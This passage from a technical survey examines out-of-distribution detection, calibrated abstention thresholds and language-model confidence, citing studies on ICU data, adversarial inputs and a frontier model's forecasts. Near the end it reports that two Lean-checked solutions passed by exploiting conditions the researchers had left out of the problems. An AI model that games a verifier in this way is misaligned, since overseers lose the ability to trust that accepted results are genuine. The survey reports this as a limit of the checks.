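*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) relaxes the definition of learnability by letting the required number of examples depend on the scenario. Even under this definition, a lack of overlap between the familiar and OOD distributions does not guarantee that detection is learnable, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. Detection does become learnable if there is a minimum gap between the distributions, or if they do not overlap and one of them has a sufficiently smooth density. If the familiar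 data also lie within a region of limited size, the same number of examples is enough for every scenario.

The procedure accepts an input only if no scenario consistent with the training data could make it OOD. With a minimum gap of 0.3, it accepts points within 0.3 of a training example. Applied to the three-unit network, with one example at each cluster centre, it rejects (1, −0.9), which is 0.4 from the nearest centre. A detector that measured distances between features would find no gap at that point. The guarantee therefore depends on an assumption about where OOD inputs lie, and familiar data alone cannot confirm that assumption.

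Unlabelled examples of future inputs can replace some of these assumptions. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) describes two approaches that use such examples. In PQ learning, the classifier may abstain on individual test inputs. In testable distribution shift learning, the algorithm either returns a classifier with low error on the test set or rejects the whole set. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) concludes from earlier hardness results that any guarantee under arbitrary shift requires either structural assumptions or allowing the model to abstain on some inputs.

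### What calibration data can certify

A threshold can carry a guarantee when future inputs resemble the data used to set it. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) estimates the error rate among accepted answers at each candidate threshold, adds a margin for sampling error, and chooses the most permissive threshold that meets the target.

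Because of the margin, certifying a low error rate takes many calibration answers. If all $n$ accepted calibration answers are correct, the 90% upper bound on the error rate is $1 - 0.1^{1/n}$. Certifying an error rate below 5% therefore takes 45 answers without a mistake, and certifying one below 1% takes 230. In *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a study of decision systems built on language models, each calibration set contained 60 to 350 answered cases. In four of six runs with a Qwen model, no candidate threshold met the 5% limit.

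The guarantee also depends on which error rate it covers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) distinguishes the chance that the system releases a wrong answer from the error rate among the answers it releases. A system that answers 100 of 1,000 questions, 40 of them incorrectly, has a 4% error rate by the first measure and 40% by the second.

Such guarantees no longer hold when the mix of inputs changes. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) notes that conformal risk control, a related method, assumes exchangeability, meaning that swapping calibration and future cases would make no statistical difference. In the example of a million inputs, raising the OOD share from 1% to 20% increases the share of accepted answers that are wrong from 3.3% to 10.1%, even though the classifier, the score and the threshold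 stay the same.

### Patients outside the training data

In a study of intensive-care data, Ulmer and colleagues left whole groups of patients out of training and tested whether each model's uncertainty would reveal them. For emergency admissions, detection was barely as good as guessing. The models' AUROC for predicting death in this group was 71% to 74%, compared with about 85% for most models on the ordinary test set. A hospital using such a model would have had worse predictions for these patients and no warning. The models' uncertainty clearly revealed only newborns, who differed from the other patients in the largest share of features.

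The same study also contains the opposite case, in which models trained on one database predicted deaths well in the other even though the two sets of records hardly overlapped when plotted. A detector that rejected every patient from the second database would have correctly identified where they came from but discarded many good predictions.

Later tests in medicine are only somewhat more encouraging. The 2026 ensemble described earlier separated newborns from familiar intensive-care patients only moderately well. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) examined abstention on cancer images from a hospital system outside the training data and on increasingly corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs. As the shift grew, accuracy on the accepted inputs fell further below the best possible level, and abstaining no longer isolated the easy cases.

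### Inputs chosen to pass the threshold

A threshold gives little protection against someone who searches for inputs that pass it. Hein and colleagues, and later Meinke and Hein, found such inputs for both ordinary networks and networks trained with outlier exposure. Replacing confidence with another detection score does not prevent this, because the search can target the new score instead. Training against such searches, as in ACET, helps, but only for the kinds of input that the training covers. An error rate measured on ordinary inputs does not apply to inputs chosen because the system gets them wrong.

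### Large vision models

The theorems about ReLU networks apply only partly to large current models. GELU networks also extrapolate almost linearly far from the data, but layer normalisation can stop logits from growing as an input is scaled up. Feature overlap does not depend on scaling, so it can still cause confident errors in these models.

Broad pretraining only slowly reduces the overlap between the features of in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs. Li and colleagues compared twelve models on ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD, which contains photographs from other classes. For each model, they trained a linear classifier on features from both collections to estimate the best any detector could do with those features. Even with the largest model, a version of DINOv2 pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect. The best ordinary detector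 did worse. Li and colleagues call the 5-point gap irreducible, though a nonlinear classifier might close some of it.

### Language models' confidence in their answers

A language model uses softmax to choose each word or word fragment, so the probability of its answer partly measures how predictable the wording is. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested whether such probabilities reveal wrong answers and unanswerable questions in five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. The AUROC was 64% to 84% for separating correct answers from wrong ones, but only 54% to 67% for separating answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

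The models' internal activations separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 97% to 99%, but a simple classifier that used only the words in the question reached 87%, so a large part of this signal came from differences in wording. On real questions from an online forum, the activations separated questions that rested on a false assumption from those that didn't with an AUROC of 69% to 73%, compared with 50% to 58% for the output probabilities. The models were about as confident when they answered questions with false assumptions as when they answered sound ones.

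Wagner therefore set separate thresholds for answerability and correctness. For an 8-billion-parameter model, this kept 75% of the correct answers, compared with 31% for a single confidence threshold. Both policies met certified limits of 15% on answering unanswerable questions and 50% on wrong answers. The second limit is very loose, and Wagner found that the models' accuracy restricted how tight it could be.

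Writing the threshold into the prompt is less precise than applying it outside the model. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 27B's confidence predicted when it would abstain. But when the instructions gave a threshold, the model put too little weight on its own confidence. A one-point rise in confidence offset only about a 0.66-point rise in the threshold.

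More capable models can also be badly overconfident. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures from geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of resolving, and to give a probability for each. After the researchers removed problems that already had solutions or were badly stated, 87 remained. The model's average forecast was 61.7%, but it solved only nine (10.3%). Its forecasts still tended to rank solved problems above unsolved ones, with an AUROC of 71.4%. A threshold of 80% would have selected nine problems, of which the model solved three, which is about three times the overall success rate but far below 80%.

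These numbers are forecasts made before an attempt, so they do not measure confidence in a finished answer. The AUROC is also imprecise because there were only nine successes. Still, the result resembles the findings on image classifiers, where confidence was more useful for ranking inputs than as a probability.

### Adding an independent check

A threshold is more useful for deciding which cases need a further check. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* suggests accepting the more confident half of the answers and either retrying the rest or sending them to a larger model or a person. This saves effort, but it leaves confident errors in the accepted half, and only checking accepted answers can catch them.

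A second check helps more if it fails on different inputs from the first. In the example of a million inputs, 3,000 OOD inputs pass the threshold. Suppose a second check misses 20% of all OOD inputs. If its misses are unrelated to those of the threshold, 600 OOD inputs pass both. If the two tend to miss the same inputs, as many as 2,000 may pass both. The second check also rejects more familiar inputs. If it independently rejects 5% of them, the number rejected by at least one check rises from 49,500 to 96,525.

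A second score computed from the same features is likely to fail on the same inputs as the first. A language model's stated confidence has a similar weakness. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) acknowledges that confidence from the model that wrote the answer is not an independent estimate, and that it is unclear whether thresholds transfer to other datasets. Checks that use other information are more promising. In the sine experiment, knowing that the true value lies between −1 and 1 would have been enough to reject many of the ensemble's answers, even when its members agreed closely.

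Formal proof, where available, is a much stronger check than a confidence threshold. Khaitan and colleagues had every claimed solution written in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step, so acceptance did not depend on the model's confidence. But Lean verifies only the statement it is given. Some proofs assumed geometric facts because Lean's library did not yet cover them. Two other solutions passed by exploiting the researchers' omission of conditions from their versions of the problems. These solutions were correct for the problems as written, but the researchers did not count them because they left the original conjectures unresolved.
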